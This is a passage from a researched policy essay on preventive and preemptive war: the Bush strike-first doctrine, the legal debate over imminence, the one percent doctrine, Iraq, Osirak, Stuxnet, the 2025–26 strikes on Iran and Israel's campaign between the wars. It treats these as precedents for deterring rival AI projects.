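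RAND accepts part of the administration's case. It calls the strict reading of Webster's *Caroline* formula archaic, because a modern attack may give no warning. Under the strict reading, the United States had no right to act against the September 11 attacks until they were over. But al-Qaeda had already attacked American targets, including two embassies and the destroyer USS *Cole*, so RAND says an earlier strike on the group could have counted as ordinary self-defense. The September 11 attacks are therefore a poor argument for changing the law, even though they did the most to promote the new doctrine.

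### The legal debate over imminence

*A more secure world* (2004), the report of a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, accepts that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. If the threat is not imminent, it says the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force. If the Council refuses, there is by definition time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment before considering force again. The panel thought it too dangerous to let states decide alone: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Kirgis (2004), in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, reads this as a clear rejection of Bush's strategy, although the panel did not name the United States.

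The chance to stop a weapons program may disappear long before an attack is near, as Israel believed about Osirak, and this weakens the panel's point about time. The panel also conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive. Each of the five permanent members has a veto, so the Council offers little help to a state that fears a program in one of them. China, for example, could veto a resolution authorizing strikes on its own data centers.

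RAND describes several attempts to loosen the imminence test without giving it up. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt would allow a state to strike when it has its last chance to stop an attack that is almost certainly coming. Greg Travalio and John Altenburg would treat an attack by a terrorist group as always imminent if the group had attacked before or had shown that it meant to. RAND objects that this would make it legal to strike first against almost any terrorist group.

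The philosopher Michael Walzer had proposed a broader test in 1977. He would permit a first strike when an enemy had shown an intent to injure and was actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. The attack need not be imminent, but the test still requires evidence of what the enemy is doing.

The Bush administration also wanted the destructiveness of the weapons to count toward the right to strike first. RAND found few, if any, scholars who thought the scale of the possible harm affected that right. It suggests a lawyer might defend the idea by arguing that greater possible harm justifies striking on weaker evidence and against a more distant attack, but says the administration had made no obvious attempt at such a legal argument.

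In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defense against nonstate actors such as terrorist groups. He proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, including the scale of the damage an attack would probably do, how probable the attack was, whether it was part of a continuing campaign, and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others. A government would need a reasonable and objective basis for believing that an attack was imminent, but it would not have to know where the attack would take place.

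Rona and Wala (2013), lawyers at the advocacy group Human Rights First, rejected Bethlehem's principles as a radical rewriting of the law and cited the right to life and the due process a state owes before it kills. Other critics objected that Bethlehem relied on the legal opinions of powerful states, whereas customary law should come from the practice of states in general. Wilmshurst and Wood, both former Foreign Office legal advisers, replied by referring to the earlier Chatham House Principles, which Wilmshurst had published. Under those principles, too, timing is not the only factor, but a state may use force only if any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself effectively.

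Bethlehem's principles would not justify the whole 2002 doctrine even if governments accepted them. They concern armed groups, and they still require imminence, though they broaden what counts as evidence of it. A strike on another government's weapons program would need a different justification.

### The arithmetic of the one percent doctrine

Policymakers have been more willing than lawyers to accept weak evidence when the danger is large. The best-known example is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Vice President Dick Cheney. In November 2001 the CIA told Cheney that al-Qaeda's leaders had met with Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event". In the passage Suskind reads in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent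 Doctrine*, Cheney says that if there is a 1 percent chance that the scientists are helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond.

A government can reach a low threshold for striking without treating anything as certain. Suppose that a strike costs 10, in whatever unit, and removes the danger completely, while a later attack would cost 100. Let *h* be the chance of that attack, as in the earlier inequality for a strike. Striking is better than doing nothing if

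*h* × 100 > 10

so it pays when the chance of attack is above 10 percent. If the later attack would cost 10,000, striking pays above 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent. One percent is the correct threshold when the attack would be exactly a hundred times as costly as the strike.

Cheney's rule goes further, because it treats a 1 percent chance of attack as a certainty. If a later attack would do 100 units of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected harm of doing nothing is 1 unit. A strike that does 10 units of harm is therefore ten times worse than doing nothing. A government following the rule would put the harm of doing nothing at 100 units and strike anyway.

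Very high stakes also make imminence irrelevant to the calculation, so a government has as much reason to strike at a danger years away as at one expected next week. Suppose the chance of attack is 2 percent a year, and the government could spend a year on diplomacy before deciding whether to strike. If an attack would cause a loss of 100 and a strike a loss of 10, waiting adds an expected loss of 2. Waiting is worthwhile if diplomacy has more than a one-in-five chance of making the strike unnecessary. If an attack would cause a loss of 10,000, waiting adds an expected loss of 200 and would be a mistake even if diplomacy were certain to succeed at the end of the year.

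Rice called the danger after September 11 "existential", which suggests a loss of this size. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival could use the same calculation to justify attacking a project many years from completion.

The calculation assumes that the government knows the chance of attack. But no intelligence agency can reliably tell a 0.05 percent chance, which is below the 0.1 percent threshold, from a 0.2 percent chance, which is above it. Evidence can hardly ever clear a suspect at that threshold, because inspectors would have to reduce the remaining doubt to less than one in a thousand. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind similarly argues that Cheney's rule separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard.

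Retaliation can change the answer. If the strike itself has a 1 percent chance of provoking a war that would also cause a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from striking rises from 10 to 110, and the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent. Against a nuclear power, a catastrophic loss is possible whether the government strikes or waits, so the size of the loss is no longer a reason to strike. The government has to show that a strike would make catastrophe less likely overall.

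Preventive attacks also set a precedent, and the harm from that is harder to measure. RAND expects such attacks to become more common if the United States treats them as acceptable, because launching them will then do other states less political damage. By the end of 2003, Israel, North Korea, China, Australia and Japan had all declared that they would consider striking first in some circumstances. A rival that adopted Cheney's rule would have to consider whether there was a 1 percent chance that the United States was about to attack it preventively.

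### Iraq as the test

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Suskind argues in WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006) that the one percent doctrine guided the policies that led to the war. But in public, officials presented Iraq's weapons as a fact rather than a small chance. They said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones and might help terrorists. Bush also argued that Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s showed that he would use nuclear or biological weapons if he had them.

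None of these claims meant that Iraq was about to attack. Keller and Mitchell note that the administration described the threat as "gathering", and class the war as preventive. RAND agrees, because the war would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed ready to launch an attack that the United States could not have preempted later. RAND also finds that the United States, unlike Israel before it bombed Osirak, did not face a closing window of opportunity. The US government's formal letter to the Security Council relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions about Iraq, so the war is a weak legal precedent for the new doctrine.

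After the invasion, investigators found no large arsenal of chemical or biological weapons and no substantial nuclear weapons program. The administration had overestimated the danger and underestimated the expense of the war, and both errors favored attacking. The invasion defeated Iraq's army quickly, but the long occupation made the war far more expensive than that early victory had suggested.

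A single false alarm does not refute the one percent doctrine, because a government that strikes whenever there is a 1 percent chance that a threat is real should expect to be wrong 99 times in 100. But defending the doctrine this way means accepting wars like the one in Iraq as a normal result of the policy.

Iraq's experience also made it harder for the United States to convince other states that they would be safe if they held back. The United States invaded Iraq even though Iraq did not have the weapons it had named as the reason for war. Saddam's history of deception made it hard for him to prove that he had disarmed. But Bush's final ultimatum demanded that Saddam and his sons leave the country within 48 hours, so by then disarmament would not have prevented the invasion. In the earlier formula for deterrence, *q*, the chance of being attacked despite complying, had become almost as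 high as *p*, the chance of being attacked for defying the threat.

RAND expected the war to affect other governments differently. It thought weaker states might give up their weapons programs, as Libya did, while stronger ones might decide they needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. RAND was not surprised that Iran was less willing than Libya to give up its program after the invasion.

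Bush kept the doctrine in his 2006 strategy, even though the weapons had not been found. CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* reports that National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley, who had helped revise the 2002 text, conceded, "We need better intelligence." According to VOA's *US Security Strategy Reaffirms Preemptive War Doctrine*, the new strategy stated a strong preference for diplomacy and identified Iran as probably the greatest future challenge. In *Statement on the 2006 National Security Strategy*, Susan Rice (2006) complained that the administration had moved a discredited doctrine from Iraq to Iran after its preoccupation with Iraq had given Iran time to pursue its nuclear ambitions.

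Hadley still defended the policy as an application of "longstanding principles of self defense" in remarks broadcast in WUSF's *Report Details National Security Strategy* (2006). But a passage of the new strategy quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine explains preemption without mentioning an imminent attack. It says that because an attack with weapons of mass destruction could be so devastating, the United States cannot stand idly by "as grave dangers materialize", and it calls this "the principle and logic of preemption".

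## Attacks on nuclear programs, from Osirak to Iran

Israel had followed a rule much like Bush's since 1981, when it bombed a reactor in Iraq to stop a weapons program from starting. The closest precedents for attacking a rival's AI project are that raid, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, and the bombing of Iran since June 2025. Each time, the attacker tried to disable a technology before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The people who proposed MAIM themselves cite Stuxnet and the campaign against Iran.

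### Osirak and the Begin doctrine

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. In 1979 saboteurs had blown up reactor parts awaiting shipment from France, and in 1980 an Egyptian physicist who worked for the Iraqi program was murdered in his Paris hotel. Israel has never admitted to either act, though many historians attribute both to the Mossad, its intelligence service. If they are right, Israel followed something like MAIM's escalation ladder, bombing the reactor after covert attacks failed to stop it.

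Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said Iraq would use the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for bombs and would start it up within months. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel thought it had to bomb it before then. An Iraqi bomb was still years away, and RAND calls the raid "a classic preventive attack". At the United Nations, Israel claimed self-defense and added that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948.

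Begin also declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, and said he expected later governments to follow the precedent. Commentators call this the Begin doctrine, and Israel applied it again in 2007 when it destroyed a reactor in Syria.

The doctrine resembles a deterrent threat because it is public and forbids a particular act, but it gives governments only weak assurance that they will be spared if they comply. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required it to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Israel did not trust the inspections and bombed the reactor. A hostile government that wants a civilian reactor cannot tell from the doctrine how to have one without being attacked.

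On June 19 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The United States voted for Resolution 487, which said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. Iran cited the resolution in June 2025 when asking the UN to condemn the attacks on its own facilities, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). By then the United States had joined the attacks, and it could veto any resolution condemning them.

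### Iraq's program after the raid

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq's leaders had drifted toward a nuclear weapons option before the 1981 raid without committing to it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein approved a secret program to enrich uranium, that is, to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235 enough for use in a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer judged that a decade later Iraq was on the verge of acquiring a nuclear weapon.

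Khidir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said on CNN in 2003 that the program had grown from 400 scientists and technicians and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is a doubtful source because other claims he made about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion proved wrong, but Braut-Hegghammer's account of a larger and more determined effort does not depend on him.

People who think the raid delayed Iraq's program reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it went to war with the United States over Kuwait. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making the American job easier. This argument assumes that Osirak would have produced a bomb sooner than the secret program would have. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the damaged reactor, thought it was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons,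 and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching. Iraq could have expelled them, or used what it learned to build a hidden reactor. The raid closed one route to a bomb, but Iraq may never have been able to use it, and Iraq worked much harder on the secret program afterward.

Secrecy then made the program difficult to attack. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, American planners began the 1991 war with two nuclear targets on their list and ended it with eight. UN inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites and, working in a defeated country, dismantled most of what the bombers had missed.

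### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to damage the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it in an operation called Olympic Games, which began under President Bush and continued under President Barack Obama. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

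According to Sanger, the attackers wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves for the failures. American officials also hoped that the operation would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Secrecy helped the sabotage last, but it also kept Stuxnet from deterring anyone while it worked. Iran received no warning or demand, and for some time it did not know that it was being attacked.

David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, and his colleagues estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Obama administration officials told Sanger that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years, though some outside experts doubted it. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that enrichment had recovered quickly, and that discovering the worm had probably helped Iran by prompting it to improve its security. The lower estimates are more convincing,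 because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing during 2010.

### What the attackers called the strikes on Iran

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran's ambassador, Iravani (2025), called the attack an act of aggression in *Letter dated 13 June 2025*. On June 22 the United States bombed the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The war lasted until June 24.

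Israel used several legal arguments at once. Its military announced a preemptive strike. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Danon and Sa’ar (2025), Israel's ambassador and foreign minister, told the Security Council that Iran's nuclear and missile programs were an "existential and imminent threat" and that Israel had used its "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The next day, Israel's deputy attorney general wrote, in a passage that Just Security quotes, that the offensive was part of an armed conflict that Iran had been waging for years.

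According to a paper on Israel's legal position in the journal *JUSTICE*, this last argument meant that Israel did not need to show in June 2025 that an attack was imminent, because a state has to justify resorting to force only at the start of a conflict. The paper also maintains that Israel could have passed the imminence test, and that the operation was not "preventive self-defense". Two supporters writing for Just Security likewise considered an ongoing conflict a better basis for the attack than anticipatory or preventive self-defense.

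Iran and Israel had fought in 2024, when Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October, but eight months passed between the second attack and Israel's June 2025 strikes. Kutty (2025), in *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense*, objects that accepting such long pauses between attack and response blurs the line between self-defense and preventive war. If Israel is right, two states that have once exchanged fire may bomb each other's laboratories years later without showing that an attack was imminent.

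The United States justified its strikes differently. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), acting ambassador Dorothy Shea called them collective self-defense on behalf of Israel, without using the words "imminent" or "preemptive". She wrote that the strikes aimed to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and to stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. She described the danger as a "potential nuclear device" and argued that, given four decades of Iranian hostility, nobody could safely assume Iran would not use such a weapon. This is an argument for a preventive attack because it rests on what a regime might do later with a weapon it does not yet have.

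The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the new war the "latest stage" of the same armed conflict. This time he mentioned imminence, but said that any analysis of it must consider decades of Iranian conduct. Past conduct cannot show that an attack is close, though it can help show what a government intends.

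Most legal commentary from outside the two governments has been critical. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that Iran was neither carrying out an armed attack nor about to begin one in June 2025. Federica D'Alessandra, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says the state that uses force must show that an attack was imminent. On the first day of the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded his board of resolutions under which attacking peaceful nuclear facilities, or threatening to, violates the UN Charter. By that standard, announcing such a strike beforehand as a deterrent threat would not make it lawful.

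### How much time the bombing bought

President Trump immediately said that the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. Within days, reporters obtained a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman said the setback was probably closer to two years.

US intelligence agencies later settled on an estimate in between, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterward, they thought it would need about nine months to a year, a delay of roughly six months. The 2026 war had not changed the estimate, partly because American attacks that year concentrated on conventional military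 targets.

These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Six months is a short delay if Iran is rushing to build one. If Iran has not decided to build one, it could be much longer before it has a bomb, and the bombing may not be the reason. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped working on a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts believe it secretly preserved parts of that effort.

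The main uncertainty is Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that counts as weapons-grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The agency believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the program, told Reuters that Iran probably still has all its nuclear material, in places too deep for US bombs to reach. American officials have considered sending ground troops to retrieve it.

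Supporters of the strikes think such estimates are too pessimistic. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, found massive damage and a significant setback. Albright also told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because practical know-how, unlike knowledge, can be destroyed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors pressure on Iran, goes further in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, saying that the strikes did more than diplomacy ever had and left Iran with no operating enrichment plant for the first time since 2006.

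The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but diplomacy had also constrained the program. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to under 4 percent. American officials estimated that this extended the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year. Inspectors could also see the material. Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concludes that whether Iran rebuilds is ultimately a political decision, as it was before the bombing.

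### Inspectors shut out

The attack interrupted inspections that might have answered some of these questions. Iran had told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

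Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on July 2, 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for letting inspectors return, but it ended that agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran wrote in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

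By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle remained. Iran blames the attacks. Its treaty obligations still apply, but it also has a military reason to refuse, since an inspector's report on the uranium would reveal its location to Iran's enemies. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and the IAEA cannot establish what the vehicles are carrying.

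### The wider record

Dan Reiter, the political scientist who counted the preemptive wars, reviewed the history of such attacks in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006). He concluded that they were generally ineffective, costly and unnecessary, and that diplomacy had done much more to slow the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His view of Osirak was much the same as Braut-Hegghammer's.

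Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they were less dismissive than Reiter about the effects, finding that attacks had delayed some programs, but they warned against assuming that the same would happen in Iran.

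Their first finding, that states attack the programs they fear most, makes the effects of attacks harder to judge. The governments running those programs are probably the least likely to give up, so if one carries on after a raid, the raid may not be the cause. This selection effect weakens the claim that attacks backfire, though less so for Iraq, where Braut-Hegghammer can trace the change in policy through the people who carried it out. It does not support the claim that attacks end programs. The clearest cases of programs ending, such as Iraq's after 1991, came with military defeat and intrusive inspections, which an attack on a nuclear power could not produce.

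### Whether "ongoing US preemption" is the right phrase

When Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", they used "preemption" for a case without an imminent attack. In June 2025 Iran had no nuclear weapon, and by the American estimate it was at least three months from one. Neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The group's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that Natanz was Israel's only nuclear target in the first round of strikes, which would be an odd choice for a government trying to stop a bomb that was nearly ready.

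Later events also weaken the argument for attacking before the opportunity passes. Israel called June 2025 the last opportunity, yet it and the United States attacked again eight months later. By November 2026, Western officials thought another round of fighting was becoming more likely, according to Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026).

The word "ongoing" suggests a different meaning. RAND uses "operational preemption" for actions within an existing conflict that weaken an enemy before it can attack or take other steps, such as dispersing its forces. If Israel and the United States were already at war with Iran, the term fits their strikes well. But the strikes would then be a poor model for MAIM, which is supposed to keep the peace between great powers that are not at war. If the United States was not already at war with Iran, its campaign was preventive.

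### Whether the threats ever deterred Iran

Threats may have influenced Iran before 2025. It stopped its warhead work in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. American intelligence agencies attributed the halt to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work, so fear of attack was at most part of the reason. Iran's response to an Israeli red line is stronger evidence. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for a bomb. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount by converting some of the material into a form that was harder to enrich further, and then accepted an interim agreement in November 2013. The line was public, and inspectors could measure whether Iran had crossed it.

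Sabotage without such a line had the opposite effect. After Iran's leading nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020, its parliament passed a law to restrict inspections and increase enrichment. Days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching to 60 percent for the first time. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway, for leverage in talks, but the attacks did not make it more cautious.

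In spring 2025 Trump gave Iran about 60 days to make a deal. This was compellence, since he wanted Iran to dismantle a program it had been running for decades. Iran kept negotiating but would not give up enrichment. Israel attacked just after the deadline, two days before the next round of talks. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, and the new war began on February 28.

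Shea had offered Iran peace and prosperity if it abandoned its nuclear ambitions. An Iranian official could easily conclude that negotiating brought no protection. The chance of being attacked despite complying, *q* in the earlier formula, had risen, although Iran never fully complied and so never tested the offer. The memorandum that ended the war in June 2026 was meant to restore some assurance. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

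The two sides had not reached a nuclear agreement by December. Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal. He also said he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer". A threat of attack gives Iran little reason to hold back if it expects to be bombed anyway.

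## Israel's campaign between the wars

Israel has struck conventional weapons far more often than nuclear targets such as Osirak and the Iranian enrichment plants. From January 2013 it repeatedly carried out limited attacks, mainly in Syria, to slow the flow of Iranian arms to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia and political party. Israelis call this the "campaign between the wars", or *mabam*, its Hebrew acronym. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on the same idea, that a state can keep disrupting a rival's build-up without starting a war.

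### From single convoys to a doctrine

The first strike hit a convoy that was reportedly taking anti-aircraft missiles from Syria to Lebanon. *The Campaign between Wars at a Crossroads* (Shelah and Valensi 2023), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), counts six attacks in 2013 and two in 2014. Israel attacked shipments of weapons it considered "game-changing", such as anti-ship missiles and longer-range missiles for hitting land targets. It let convoys of ordinary rockets and anti-tank missiles pass.

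Lieutenant General Gadi Eisenkot, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) from 2015 to 2019, turned these operations into doctrine. The IDF's 2015 strategy paper treated the campaign as part of routine security. The 2018 edition gave the campaign its own chapter and made it the main tool of a "prevention and influence approach". By then Israel was also trying to keep militias allied with Iran from establishing themselves in Syria.

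Eisenkot and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, described the doctrine in 2019 in the Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars*. They called it "preemptive warfare", and in 2021 Eisenkot's successor, Aviv Kochavi, called it a "preemptive war". But the strikes were preventive by the standard distinction, because Kochavi said the campaign's purpose was to reduce the enemy's capabilities before the next war, whenever that came. In *The Dominance of Prevention in Israeli Strategic Culture* (2022), Shapira, a reserve brigadier general in Israeli military intelligence, uses the more accurate term "operational prevention". Shapira adds that the campaign stays short of war but sometimes involves armed conflict. In February 2018, for example, Syrian anti-aircraft fire brought down an Israeli F-16.

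### How the strikes stayed below the threshold of war

Each strike required intelligence good enough to find a particular shipment or warehouse. Under Eisenkot, the IDF moved leadership of the campaign from the air force to Military Intelligence. Planners sometimes chose a time and method to avoid killing anyone. Eisenkot and Siboni describe a strict process for judging how quickly an operation might escalate. Eisenkot regarded being drawn into a full war, or even a war of attrition, as a failure of the doctrine.

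Israel usually did not admit responsibility for its attacks, which made it easier for its enemies to leave them unanswered. Those enemies still knew who was attacking them and roughly why. The Syrian government blamed Israel for the first attack, though it denied that the attack had hit a weapons convoy. Iran, by contrast, did not know who was attacking it or why while Stuxnet was damaging its centrifuges.

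The attacks were short and separate. Based on figures in Kaduri's *The Campaign between the Wars in Syria* (2023), another INSS study, Israel attacked about once every 18 days in 2018 and 2019, and about once every 10 days from 2020 to 2022. Israel could keep this up without mobilizing its reserves. The gaps between attacks let the other side absorb a loss without facing a continuous assault, but also gave it time to find another route.

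Israel's opponents had different reasons for restraint. The Syrian government was fighting a civil war and at first did not respond. Hezbollah, which was fighting in the same war, set two red lines: Israel must not strike inside Lebanon or kill Hezbollah's members in Syria. Russia sent aircraft and air defenses to Syria in September 2015 to save President Bashar al-Assad. Israel's raids did not threaten that aim, and the Israeli and Russian militaries set up a channel to avoid clashes. In 2022, Israel took an evasive position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, partly to protect its air force's freedom to operate over Syria.

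Iran fired about 20 rockets at Israel in May 2018, after a large Israeli bombardment. Assad later asked Iran not to attack Israel from Syrian territory, because Israel's raids were disrupting reconstruction. According to Kaduri, Iran complied in 2022, but militias it supported attacked American and coalition forces five times that year, apparently in retaliation for Israeli strikes.

*The Fly on the Elephant's Back* (Ortal, 2021) gives a more basic reason why Israel could strike so freely in Syria. Iran and its allies had not yet built up enough missiles there to threaten Israeli cities. Israel struck far less often in Lebanon and Gaza, where Hezbollah and Hamas already had large arsenals. Ortal, a brigadier general who headed an IDF research center, compares the campaign to a fly riding on an elephant and admiring the dust they raise. The elephant stands for Israel's ability to win a full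 war.

The campaign was still dangerous despite its limits. In January 2015 a daylight Israeli air strike killed six Hezbollah men and an Iranian general near the Golan Heights. Ten days later Hezbollah fired at least four anti-tank missiles at an Israeli convoy, killing two soldiers. Neither side wanted a war, but Shelah and Valensi point out that a few more deaths would probably have brought a much larger Israeli response.

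### How many strikes, and against what

Kaduri counted 145 air attacks in Syria attributed to Israel between 2018 and 2022: 18 in the first year, then 22, 36, 36 and 33. The count relies on public reports, so it leaves out attacks that stayed secret. Totals for other periods vary widely. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Syria policy could be coming to new crossroads* cites reports of around 100 attacks on arms convoys by August 2017, and Eisenkot's January 2019 statement that Israel had struck Iranian targets thousands of times. These totals probably measure different things, since one night's raid can hit many targets.

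Israel's targets also changed. Only four of the air attacks reported in 2022 were meant to stop a weapons transfer, which had been the campaign's original purpose. Nearly half the targets belonged to the Syrian government, and four attacks closed the international airports at Damascus or Aleppo. Israel was trying to make Assad restrain Iran, which was a form of compellence. But his government did not control what Israel wanted stopped, because Iran often moved weapons without his approval or knowledge.

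### Whether repeated strikes add up to deterrence

Practitioners say that the strikes both weaken an enemy and deter it. Eisenkot and Siboni combine the two in a single goal: "Delay war and deter enemies by constantly weakening their force buildup processes". The analyst Yaakov Lappin argues that the strikes deter by showing enemies that Israel can reach them at any time. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, says more broadly of Israel's wars since 1948 that after enough costly defeats, some of its enemies understood that attacking was a bad idea and made peace.

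Oren's argument supports winning wars more than it supports bombing convoys. Egypt made peace after several full-scale wars, in a treaty that returned the Sinai Peninsula, whereas the campaign between the wars was designed to avoid such wars.

The claim about lessons also combines two different aims, stopping attacks and stopping the build-up. Assad's request to Iran is good evidence that the strikes discouraged attacks from Syria. There is less evidence that they made Iran want to send fewer weapons. Let *v* be the value to Iran of a shipment that arrives, *k* the cost of sending it and *f* the share of shipments that Israel destroys. Sending another shipment is worthwhile as long as

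(1 − *f*)*v* > *k*

If a shipment costs Iran a tenth of what it is worth on arrival, Israel has to destroy more than nine in ten shipments to give Iran a reason to stop. If Israel destroys half, Iran needs twice as many shipments to deliver the same number of weapons. That delay can be valuable, but Iran still has a reason to continue.

Observers found something close to this. Kaduri concluded that Israel was delaying the build-up without disrupting it. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence, also thought the campaign had reached an impasse. Iran and Hezbollah changed routes, and some production moved underground. In 2023, according to Jusoor's *Israeli Strikes in Syria in 2023*, they used low-flying helicopters to carry equipment from airports to the militias.

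The delay was still an achievement. In 2017 Eisenkot told the Israeli cabinet that Iran planned to put 100,000 Shiite fighters in Syria. By early 2023 there were about 20,000, though the 100,000 figure is an Israeli account of an Iranian plan. Eisenkot said in 2019 that Hezbollah had hoped for hundreds of medium- and long-range precision missiles but had only a small number.

But Hezbollah and Iran had responded to the strikes on those missiles by moving production into Lebanon. Israel publicly identified three sites there in 2018 and generally left them alone for fear of war. Shelah and Valensi argue that Hezbollah concluded from this restraint that Israel would do almost anything to avoid a war, so it could arm itself safely behind the red lines and take more risks. Israel's enemies may have learned from the strikes both how precise and how cautious it was.

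The campaign also changed Iran's priorities. Aharon Haliva, then head of Israeli military intelligence, said in November 2022 that Israel had moved from the "back rows" to the front row of Iran's conflicts, partly because of the campaign. Shelah and Valensi think it encouraged Iran, Hezbollah and Palestinian groups to coordinate more closely. Strikes on weapons shipments do not deter an enemy if they make it more hostile, even if they leave it with fewer missiles.

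### October 2023 and the fall of Assad

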